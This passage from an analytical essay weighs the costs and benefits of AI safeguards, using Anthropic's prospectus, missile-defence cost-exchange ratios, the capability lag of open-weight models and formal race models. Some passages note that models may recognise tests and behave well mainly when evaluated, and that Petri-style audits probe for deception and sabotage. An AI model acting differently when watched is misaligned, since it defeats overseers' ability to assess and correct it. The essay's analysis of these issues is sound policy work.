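They also disagree about the benefit. Alexander thinks that safety rules do nothing or slightly more harm than good in most possible futures, but that in a few they prevent extinction or something comparable, and that this easily justifies a cost of 1 or 2%. Krishnan doubts that the particular rules under discussion would reduce that risk much, in which case even a rule that costs little may not be worth it.

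### What delay has cost Anthropic

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, with the US securities regulator on 26 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company disclosed it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect its models' parameters from theft. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The blog Tech Trenches quotes a further warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

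Finding a problem too late is also expensive. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a passage saying that a company that discovers capabilities only after release may have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". Some tests save the developer from a costly withdrawal, so the net cost of testing is lower than its price.

These are warnings about what might happen, and they come from a document in which 93 of the 335 pages cover risks. A company preparing to sell shares has reason to list every danger, since investors may sue over one it left out. It also has reason not to frighten investors by saying it might give up profits. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understated its willingness to pay real costs for safety because it didn't want to frighten them.

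Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has been more specific about Mythos, a model that the company announced in April but then considered too dangerous for general release. According to Tech Trenches, he wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In his November essay he says more generally that Anthropic has at many points sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". He was defending his company's record, and nobody can observe how large its lead would have been otherwise. But if he is even roughly right, Anthropic lost far more of its lead by holding Mythos back than by using its filters.

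A developer that holds back a finished model loses sales and lets rivals catch up in the market, but its own researchers can keep using the model, and rivals who learn by copying have to wait. If it instead postpones training the next model, its existing products stay on sale, but every later model may arrive late. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic kept releasing products throughout the autumn, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November.

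Its finances allow a rough estimate of what a training delay could cost. Mowshowitz reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the quarter before. If a six-week delay stopped this growth for its duration, and growth then resumed at the same rate, revenue would stay about 16% below its previous path. In a quarter of that size, the loss would be $2.7 billion. This is a pessimistic case, because growth also comes from new customers for existing models.

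Investors do not seem to have expected anything so bad. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of 30 November, when Amodei's essay put the delay at six weeks or more. The rise is weak evidence that investors thought the delay harmless, because they had known since October that it would be more than a month, and Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that day.

### Comparing 2% with two months

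Suppose a developer leads its nearest rival by three months. To compare a financial cost with a delay, we need to convert computing power into time. Alexander equates ten times as much computing power with a lead of one to two years.

If safeguards add 2% to the cost of training, a fixed budget buys 1/1.02 as much computing power. On Alexander's scale, this sets the developer back between three and six days (log₁₀(1.02), or 0.0086, times one to two years). A two-month delay sets it back about 60 days.

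| Cost of the safeguard | Lead lost if ten times the computing is worth one year | Lead lost if it is worth two years | What remains of a 90-day lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% on training costs | 3 days | 6 days | 84 to 87 days |
| 10% on training costs | 15 days | 30 days | 60 to 75 days |
| Two-month delay | 60 days | 60 days | 30 days |

On the same scale, safeguards would have to add between 21% and 46% to training costs to do as much damage as the delay. The conversion is rough because Alexander was comparing the total computing power of two countries. A developer that can raise 2% more money may not lose any time.

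Delays can also accumulate. A developer that always spends 2% on safeguards stays three to six days behind where it would otherwise be, but one that waits two months after each model before starting the next loses another two months every time. A second wait would put it a month behind its rival. It can avoid this by developing the next model while the finished one waits for release.

Alexander's estimate therefore supports his conclusion that the testing and reporting rules of the time would hardly affect the race with China. But it doesn't show that a waiting period set by law would have as little effect.

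### Which safeguards customers will pay for

A safeguard pays for itself if it brings in enough extra revenue to cover its cost. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei attributes Anthropic's commercial success to its aim of building safe AI, because businesses want models they can easily control and understand. The company told investors in its draft prospectus that safe and reliable AI was a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it". But Wang and Soni report that it also called the returns on its safety investments unclear.

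Businesses will pay for some kinds of safety. A company whose AI agent deletes a database or sends private records to the wrong person suffers the damage itself, and it can try several agents before choosing one. Krishnan regards much of AI safety as ordinary engineering of this kind, which a company would simply call "product".

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), technology policy researcher Will Rinehart says he thinks competition has improved alignment more broadly. He describes Petri, a system in which one AI model puts another through realistic situations to try to draw out deception, sabotage or help with misuse, and a third model scores the result. Developers that want to release models quickly need to find faults quickly, and a score gives their engineers something to improve. Over 2025, scores for misaligned behaviour fell substantially at Anthropic,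 and Google and OpenAI also made significant progress.

The timing fits Rinehart's explanation but doesn't establish it, because the same companies also employ people who want to make AI safe for its own sake. He says xAI was "a different story altogether", so competition alone was evidently not enough there. The models may also behave worse outside tests than their scores indicate. Anthropic's draft prospectus says models may be aware that they are being tested, and calls this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Engineers who work to improve a test score may also produce a model that behaves well mainly in tests. Rinehart warns that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable.

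Customers have much less reason to pay for safeguards that protect other people. A filter against biological weapons does nothing for an accountant and sometimes interrupts a biologist's legitimate work. That is presumably why Anthropic advertised how much less often its new models would interrupt users. Competition gives a developer a good reason to eliminate false alarms, as Anthropic's researchers did with their classifiers. But a developer can also interrupt users less often by blocking fewer dangerous requests, and an ordinary customer can't tell which the developer has done.

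Security against theft falls between these cases. Krishnan points out that a frontier model's parameters are worth billions of dollars, so a developer would protect them even if it cared about nobody else. Alexander adds that the same protection keeps them from Chinese spies, so it may help to preserve a lead. But the developer has a commercial reason to spend only as much as a theft would cost it, however much damage thieves could do to others.

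Developers also share the benefit of avoiding a public disaster. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models did no harm. Suppose an incident would cost each of five developers $10 billion, and one of them could prevent it by spending $20 billion. Together the five would avoid $50 billion in losses, but the developer that paid would spend $20 billion to avoid a $10 billion loss, so it would have no commercial reason to prevent the incident.

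Safeguards that delay a release are the hardest to justify commercially. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Customers notice when a model is late, but they can't see the accident that the delay may have prevented, and most of the people it would have harmed may not be customers.

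### The race to the top

Amodei's "race to the top" gives developers reasons to adopt safeguards that customers would not pay for. Besides the influence of recruits, his November essay describes other ways good practice can spread: companies can adopt safety methods that a competitor has published, customers and the press sometimes put pressure on developers, and detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry.

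The effect on recruits matters because employees see more of a company than customers do. An AI researcher can tell whether a company takes testing seriously, and may care about people who will never use its products. If such researchers are scarce, a company may adopt a safeguard to attract them even if the safeguard adds nothing to sales. But the company will spend only as much as those recruits are worth to it, and researchers who put pay or faster progress first give it a reason to spend less on safeguards.

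One recent case fits Amodei's account. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and by the end of the month the White House accord had recommended similar steps for the industry. Public alarm after the summer's incidents may have contributed more to that recommendation than Anthropic's example did. But embedded evaluators were also relatively easy for other companies to copy, because they can work alongside existing staff and need not slow a company down much.

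Amodei acknowledges that a company pursuing a race to the top has more influence on the others if it leads, but also speeds up the field by staying in front. Faster progress in AI is therefore one downside of the strategy, and no company's safety budget includes it.

Anthropic also can't count on other companies copying its safeguards. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a warning in the prospectus that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, leaving risks that Anthropic can't remove on its own. Rivals are most likely to copy safeguards that add little expense or delay. A filter that adds 1% to running costs may be worth having if it helps a company recruit a few good people. Few companies would hold back a finished model for four months for the same reason, and a rival that didn't wait would gain much of the lead that Anthropic gave up.

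## When getting round a safeguard costs less than maintaining it

A filter that costs its developer very little may still achieve nothing if misusers have an even cheaper counter-measure, which is any way of defeating or avoiding a safeguard, including using a rival product that lacks it. Military planners faced a similar problem with missile defence and compared the two sides' costs using the cost-exchange ratio, the amount the defender must spend to offset each unit of the attacker's spending. If the ratio is 5, the defender must spend another $5 to offset each extra $1 the attacker spends.

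### Missiles and interceptors

In the 1960s the US Army was developing Nike-X, a system for shooting down Soviet missiles aimed at American cities. American analysts estimated its ratio at 20. The ratio was so high partly because the attacker chooses where each warhead goes, while the defender has to cover every possible target. Suppose ten cities each have short-range interceptors. An attacker could aim one new warhead at any of the ten, so the defender needs ten new interceptors to be sure of stopping it.

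Decoys raise the ratio further. There is no air in space to slow a light object, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and a defender who can't tell them apart has to shoot at both. From 1970 the United States also began fitting individual missiles with several warheads each. One more missile could then require dozens more interceptors.

If the United States and the Soviet Union each answered the other's interceptors with more missiles, both would spend heavily and end up with larger arsenals and little protection. They therefore agreed to limit their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Each could defend only its capital and one field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each site. In 1974 they cut this to one site each.

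President Reagan revived the idea of a national defence in 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that critics called Star Wars. Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, wrote in a February 1985 note that the Soviets were arguing that SDI would force them to build more missiles. The State Department's Office of the Historian reproduces the note in its *Editorial Note* on a speech given that month by Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser.

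Nitze's speech answered the Soviet argument. According to Time, he said that a defence would have to survive an attack on itself. It would also have to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning adding to the defence must cost less than the extra missiles needed to overcome the addition. That means the ratio must be below 1. The White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), a directive to officials, explains that a rival would have a strong incentive not to build new missiles if they cost more than the United States spent on stopping them.

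The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that advances in technology had already removed the cost objection. It quoted a Soviet claim that counter-measures would cost only 1 to 2% as much as the defence, and argued that such estimates were far too low. The Soviet claim compares total costs, but Nitze's test concerns only the cost of the next addition. A defence could pass his test even if its first satellites had been ruinously expensive. It could also fail the test and still be useful against an enemy with a few missiles and no money for more.

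Supporters of a defence had a reason to relax the test of cost-effectiveness at the margin. A memo published by the Office of the Historian describes a draft directive that would have replaced it with a requirement that a deployment be an integral part of the whole system, a description that could be applied to almost any component. Reagan kept cost-effectiveness at the margin among the criteria in *National Security Decision Directive 261*, and the United States never deployed the system he had imagined.

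### Richardson's model and the treaty's record

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with two equations. If *x* and *y* are the two sides' stocks of arms, then in each year

change in *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

change in *y* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, while *a* and *b* measure how strongly the burden of its own arms makes each side cut back. The terms *g* and *h* stand for grievances or ambitions that lead each side to arm whatever the other does. The race settles down if the product of the burdens, *ab*, is greater than the product of the reactions, *kl*, and otherwise escalates without limit.

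Suppose both burdens are 0.5 and both grievances are 10. If each side's reaction is 0.3, both stocks settle at 50, where each year reaction adds 15, grievance adds 10 and the burden removes 25. With reactions of 0.4 the stocks settle at 100, and with reactions of 0.6 they never stop growing. One side can overreact without causing endless growth if the other reacts weakly enough. With reactions of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, *kl* is 0.16, which is less than the *ab* of 0.25, so the race still settles.

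Now let *x* be the number of one side's interceptors and *y* the number of the other's missiles. Capping *x*, as the ABM Treaty did, stops more missiles from leading to more interceptors, so in the model *y* always settles.

The treaty prevented a race in interceptors. The United States closed its only site in early 1976, a few months after completing it, and the Soviet Union kept one around Moscow. But the two countries' long-range nuclear warheads increased from roughly 8,000 in 1972 to more than 20,000 by the late 1980s. A companion agreement had frozen the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The arsenals might have grown even faster without the treaty. But with so few interceptors in those years, most of the growth probably had other causes, though fear of a future defence may have contributed.

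Wohlstetter (1974) argued that a country's response to a rival's build-up depends on whether the effort seems worth sacrificing other goals, so not every build-up provokes an equal or greater one. Richardson's *k* and *l* therefore reflect choices that can change. Restraint need not be mutual either. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) disputes the claim that rivals hold back when the United States does. In 1985 the White House complained that the Soviet Union had not shown the hoped-for restraint and was building a radar near Krasnoyarsk that the treaty forbade, a violation the Soviet government admitted in 1989.

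The United States left the treaty in 2002. President George W. Bush wanted a defence against a handful of missiles from states such as North Korea, and thought the treaty was out of date because the Soviet Union no longer existed. A high cost-exchange ratio also mattered less for a defence against such small arsenals.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The ABM Treaty is a poor argument for having fewer AI safeguards. The superpowers limited missile defences because each side's defences threatened the other's ability to retaliate, which gave it a reason to build more missiles. A filter on an AI model doesn't threaten anyone in this way, and someone who wants to make a biological weapon would not lose interest if developers removed their filters.

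A superpower like the Soviet Union would spend almost anything to keep its nuclear deterrent, but many criminals who misuse AI have little money, skill or patience and will give up if it becomes too much trouble. However, once somebody publishes a way round a software safeguard, others can use it almost free of charge, whereas every new missile costs money. Developers have a similar advantage, because they can improve a safeguard for all their users at once.

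The most important difference is that a missile has to get past its target's defences, whereas someone who wants to misuse AI can switch from a well-guarded model to another one.

### When a high ratio is worth paying

Suppose misuse is worth 50 to somebody, and getting round a safeguard now costs him 20. Each 10 the developer spends on the safeguard raises that cost by 1, so the ratio is 10, far above Nitze's limit. But the developer needs to raise it by only 30, which would cost 300. The misuser would then have to pay 50 to gain 50, so he would gain nothing overall. If the misuse would have done 1,000 of harm, the safeguard is well worth its price to society, even if the developer would not have suffered any of that harm.

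Deterrence costs the ratio multiplied by the misuser's present profit, here 10 × 30 = 300. Even at Nike-X's ratio of 20, it would cost 600, still less than the harm. But if misuse were worth 150 to him, deterrence would cost 1,300 at the original ratio and would no longer be worthwhile. Whether deterrence is worthwhile therefore depends on how much the misuser values success as well as on the ratio.

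The number of misusers matters too. If ten people were in the same position, the same 300 would deter all of them and prevent 10,000 of harm. A missile defence gets more expensive with each missile it has to stop, but a developer can use one safeguard against everybody who might misuse its model.

The result changes if the misuser has an unguarded substitute. Suppose he can get a rival model that is just as useful to him for 25. He will either get round the safeguard or use the rival model, whichever costs him less.

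| Spent on the safeguard | His cost of getting round it | His profit from doing so | His profit from the substitute | What he does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 25 | Gets round it |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | Either |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 25 | Uses the substitute |
| 300 | 50 | 0 | 25 | Uses the substitute |
| 1,000 | 120 | −70 | 25 | Uses the substitute |

No amount of spending deters him. Spending more than 50 only sends him to the rival, and the victims suffer the same harm as before.

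However, if the substitute were so weak that misusing it was worth only 20 to him, he would lose 5 by using it, and spending 300 on the better model would deter him again. A safeguard on a leading model is therefore most useful against harms that only leading models make possible. As with OpenAI's competitor clause, this reasoning applies to misuse, not to models that act against their developers' wishes.

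### How far behind the substitutes are

Open-weight models are the most obvious substitutes, because users can remove their safeguards and the developer cannot take back a published model. People seeking to misuse AI may also turn to a supplier that the rules exempt, or one in another country. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models reportedly so far does not cover open ones. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Chinese developers were improving their open-weight models' hacking abilities while some American companies slowed releases over security risks.

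The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how far behind these substitutes are. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks on computer networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

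Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, made similar estimates, both for hacking and for general capability.

| Estimate | What it covers | How far open-weight models trail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |

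In its lower figure for general capability, Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up when its score is not significantly worse than the closed model's, while the stricter test requires a higher score. The October estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.3, a newer model than AISI tested. The estimate doesn't show that the lag has grown since July, because the two organisations used different tests.

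The true lag may be longer than these figures suggest. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. The forum post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased.

The gap also depends on the task. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding weaknesses in software, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On a test of turning weaknesses into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2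 but was far behind the leading American models at building attacks. AISI saw exceptionally large jumps in two closed models in April 2026, and says its estimate of the lag does not predict whether open models will repeat them.

An open model that is capable enough is also cheap to run. AISI found that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro was considerably less successful. A misuser who switches to an open model may therefore save money, even before counting the effort of getting round a closed model's safeguards.

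### What a few months are worth

On these estimates, a safeguard on a new closed model keeps its most dangerous abilities from many misusers for perhaps half a year, until an open model has the same abilities. After that, the safeguard mainly stops people who would not bother to switch to the open model. AISI calls this gap preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems.

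Suppose misuse of a new model would cause 100 units of harm a month, and a safeguard that prevents all of it costs 30 units a month. An equally capable open model appears after six months. By then the safeguard has prevented 600 units of harm at a cost of 180. If everyone intent on misuse switches to the open model, the safeguard no longer prevents any harm, and the full 100 units a month begins. But if defenders have used the six months to repair half of the weaknesses, the harm begins at 50 units a month. Over the next year, those repairs prevent another 600 units of harm, as much as the safeguard prevented directly.

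How useful the six months are therefore depends heavily on how quickly defenders work. Software companies can write many repairs in that time, but users also have to install them. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Six months is much less useful against a biological weapon if the best protection is a vaccine that takes years to develop. AISI's figures cover only hacking, so the lag for biology could be quite different.

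If developers guard each new model in turn, misusers can remain about six months behind the frontier indefinitely. Misusers' abilities still grow as the frontier moves, but defenders always see the next dangers first. Guarding a released model may not preserve the whole lag, because followers can still learn from it.

### Spend more, spend less or protect the target

Spending more on a safeguard makes sense when misusers have no good substitute and the developer can make misuse difficult or expensive enough that they give up. It can also make sense when the developer's lead will last only a few months, if the safeguard prevents enough harm in that time. Once a good substitute exists, the same money will usually do more good elsewhere.

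Making the safeguard cheaper is useful in both cases. If the developer had to spend only 2, rather than 10, to add 1 to the misuser's cost, deterrence would cost 60 instead of 300. The misuser would still switch to a substitute priced at 25, but the developer would pay much less to deter him until it appeared. The fall in the running cost of Anthropic's filters is an example. A cheap safeguard may also be worth keeping after the substitute appears, if only to stop careless or impulsive misuse.

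Protecting the target works against every model, including those already on misusers' computers. If better security cuts the value of a successful attack from 50 to 15, the misuser in the example loses money whether he spends 20 getting round the safeguard or 25 on the substitute. AI can help with this work. Z.ai has published a list of 2,436 weaknesses it says it found in 269 open-source software projects, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July.

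Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, and a hospital can't adapt that fast. Delangue's argument fits a large software company that can repair a product for all its users at once, but Papadatos's objection applies to the thousands of organisations that have few security staff and run old systems an AI developer can't repair for them.

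Rivals can also agree on limits. The ABM Treaty limited the defence, but an AI agreement would need to limit the release of dangerous models without safeguards. If this raised the price of the substitute from 25 to 50, the developer's 300 would deter the misuser again. Every supplier near the frontier would have to take part, since one that stayed out could still offer a substitute for 25. Published model parameters would be easier to detect than a secret training run because they are public, although thieves could still leak parameters.

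Such an agreement cannot recall models that people have already downloaded, and a permanent ban on new ones would sacrifice benefits. Open-weight models let users keep their data private and adapt a model to their own work, and some safety research, including AISI's, depends on them. A delay would preserve more of these benefits. In August, Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, but by mid-October Epoch AI ranked it as the leading open-weight model, so any delay to its general release lasted about two months at most. If every developer waited six months longer before publishing the parameters of models with dangerous hacking abilities, a six-month lag would become twelve months, and defenders would have twice as long to prepare.

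## What formal models of a development race predict

Many arguments about AI safety depend on how developers react to one another. Some hold, for example, that a larger lead gives a developer time for safety, or that openness makes rivals less afraid of each other. Researchers have examined such claims in formal models that give developers more choices than the two-developer example did. These models can show what follows from their assumptions, but they are not evidence of how real companies or governments behave.

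### A race decided by capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so each unit of safety slows a team by one unit. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

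Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if its enmity is 0, and minds a rival's success as much as a disaster if it is 1.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it, where *e* is enmity. It can also overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worth almost *s* − Δ. It accepts defeat if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which means that *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

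With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. The leader could also be twice as safe if a unit of safety reduced speed by only half a unit, because the second team would then have to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap.

The leader in this model uses its whole lead for safety, because winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly. A real developer might prefer to keep some of its lead for later, or use it to increase sales.

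### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is high, differences in capability matter more than the speed a team can gain by cutting safety. The table gives the average risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when *µ* is 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
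| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When every team's capability is public, this is because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. The average gap between them falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five, so the leader can take fewer safety precautions without losing its lead.

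Adding teams can instead lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities can make the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know anyone's capability can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result. If it knows that a rival is just behind, it has to cut safety to stay ahead. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as knowing some or all capabilities, but knowing all of them is not always the most dangerous case. With two teams and both *µ* and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if every team knows all capabilities.

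### Sharing the winner's profits

Enmity is the easiest part of this model for developers to change by agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every developer to give a fixed share of any extremely large AI profits to good causes. Losing is then less bad for a developer, because the winner keeps less and the loser values some of what the winner gives away.

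Suppose developers value a donated dollar as much as one they keep. Pledging half the profits then halves enmity, and with a lead of 0.2, the risk falls from 80% to 60%. Both sides gain, with the leader's expected payoff rising from 0.2 to 0.4 and its rival's from 0 to 0.2.

If developers value a donated dollar at only 60 cents, the same pledge lowers enmity to 0.625 and the risk to 68%. The leader's payoff is then 0.26 and its rival's is 0.10, both still higher than with no pledge. A leader so far ahead that it can already be completely safe gains nothing by joining, and would lose if it valued donations less than its own profits.

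Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has joined, so that no company gives up profits alone. Enforcing it may be harder because, as they acknowledge, a company with enormous profits from AI might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### Speed, risk and the length of the race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model the race as a series of steps. Safe developers pay a cost at each step. Unsafe developers pay nothing and move *s* times as fast, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. The first to finish wins a large prize, which is split if there is a tie. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate their best strategy, so successful strategies spread.

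Suppose a safe developer needs 100 steps to finish the race, an unsafe one moves 1.5 times as fast, the prize is 300 and nobody suffers a setback. Two safe developers split the prize after 100 steps and get 150 each, or 1.5 per step. Two unsafe developers also get 150 each, but after 67 steps, which is 2.25 per step. An unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize, or 4.5 per step, and its rival gets nothing. The next table allows for the risk of a setback and leaves out the small earnings along the way, which hardly matter in a short race.

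| Risk of a setback if unsafe | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Which behaviour spreads | Which is better for the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.5 | 3.6 | 1.8 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 90% | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.23 | Safe | Safe |

Safety is better for the pair if the risk of a setback is above 33%, because 1.5 is then more than 2.25 multiplied by the chance of avoiding one. In general, the risk must be above 1 − 1/*s*.

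Safe development spreads without help only if it does better on average than unsafe development against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Against such a rival, a safe developer averages 0.75 per step. An unsafe developer averages 3.375 times its chance of avoiding a setback, so safety does better only if the risk of a setback is above 78%. The general threshold is 1 − 1/(3*s*).

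When the risk is between 33% and 78%, a law that makes all developers act safely leaves them better off. Above 78%, they act safely without a law. Below 33%, the law does harm by the model's standard. At a risk of 20%, for example, it would cut each developer's payoff from 1.8 to 1.5.

This argument against regulation depends on counting earnings per step, which makes an earlier prize more valuable. If only the total mattered, two unsafe developers would share the same 300 as two safe ones and run an extra risk of losing it, so mutual safety would always be better for them.

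The model also includes only the developers' payoffs, not harm to the public. Han and colleagues find that the short-race thresholds stay the same if a setback harms the other developers too. At a risk of 20%, the two developers together gain 0.6 per step by being unsafe. If the expected harm to outsiders were more than 0.6 per step, a law requiring safety would benefit society even though it lowered the developers' payoffs.

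Making safe development almost as fast as unsafe development helps less than one might expect. If unsafe developers are 1% faster, two competing developers are jointly better off being safe at any risk above 1%, but safety doesn't spread without help until the risk exceeds 67%. This is because the faster developer takes the whole prize, however small its advantage.

In a very long race, the final prize is too distant to matter much compared with what a developer earns at each step. Suppose two developers compete in a market worth 4 per step, safety costs 1, and customers have a 50% chance of discovering that a product is unsafe and refusing it. With a setback risk of 20%, a developer earns more by being safe, whether its rival is safe (1 against 0.96) or unsafe (1.8 against 1.2). Yet each developer would earn more if both were unsafe (1.2) than if both were safe (1).

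Han and colleagues conclude that in such cases regulators should encourage risk-taking, perhaps by monitoring less. This conclusion depends even more on leaving the public out of the model, because the developers gain only 0.2 each by taking a one-in-five risk of disaster.

Adding more developers makes it more likely that at least one will be unsafe and win. In short races this raises the upper threshold, so regulation becomes useful over a wider range of risks. The pattern of connections between developers also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) find that unsafe behaviour is much less common when a few developers have many connections and most have few, but that the results hardly change when every developer has the same number. They suggest that regulators could influence everyone by concentrating on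 a few well-connected developers.

### Whom to subsidise

Governments could also try to make developers safer by changing the price of computing power. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), each developer decides how much computing power to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a developer with a performance of 3 has a 75% chance of beating a rival with a performance of 1.

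Better performance can make a system harder to keep safe. Jensen and colleagues define safety as the odds against causing a disaster, so odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance of avoiding one. They measure the trade-off with a number, θ. A 1% rise in performance lowers safety by about θ%.

Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them. If a developer quadruples the computing power for both, its performance doubles. The added safety doubles its odds of avoiding a disaster, but the better performance divides those odds by 2 to the power θ.

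| θ | Odds before | Odds after | Chance of avoiding disaster, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 9 | 12.7 | 90%, then 93% |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 90%, then 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 4.5 | 90%, then 82% |

Real developers might not quadruple both, so Jensen and colleagues use a computer to find each developer's best spending plan given its rival's. The threshold is the same. When two developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes them safer if θ is below 1 and less safe if it is above 1. If safety and performance grow at different rates, the threshold changes. A tax on AI chips would therefore improve safety only if safety gets harder quickly enough as performance improves.

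A government that subsidises just one developer also has to consider how the other will respond. Jensen and colleagues study a leader that gets more performance than its rival from the same computing power, and a subsidy that halves the price one of them pays. The results below apply when either developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins.

| How strongly performance harms safety | What works better |
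| --- | --- |
| Weakly or not at all | Subsidising the laggard rather than the leader |
| Fairly strongly | Subsidising the leader |
| Very strongly | Subsidising neither |

When the trade-off is weak, both developers are willing to invest in safety. Subsidising the leader leaves the laggard further behind and pushes it to cut corners on safety, so helping the laggard works better. When the trade-off is fairly strong, both are tempted to cut corners, and subsidising the leader makes it somewhat less tempted to do so. When the trade-off is very strong, any extra computing power improves performance more than safety.

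A subsidy large enough to put the other developer practically out of the race can make the risk as small as the government likes, because the favoured developer can then concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy to the same developer may increase the risk. The large subsidy works only if the developer mainly wants to beat its rival. If it values better AI for its own sake, it may keep racing even without a serious rival.

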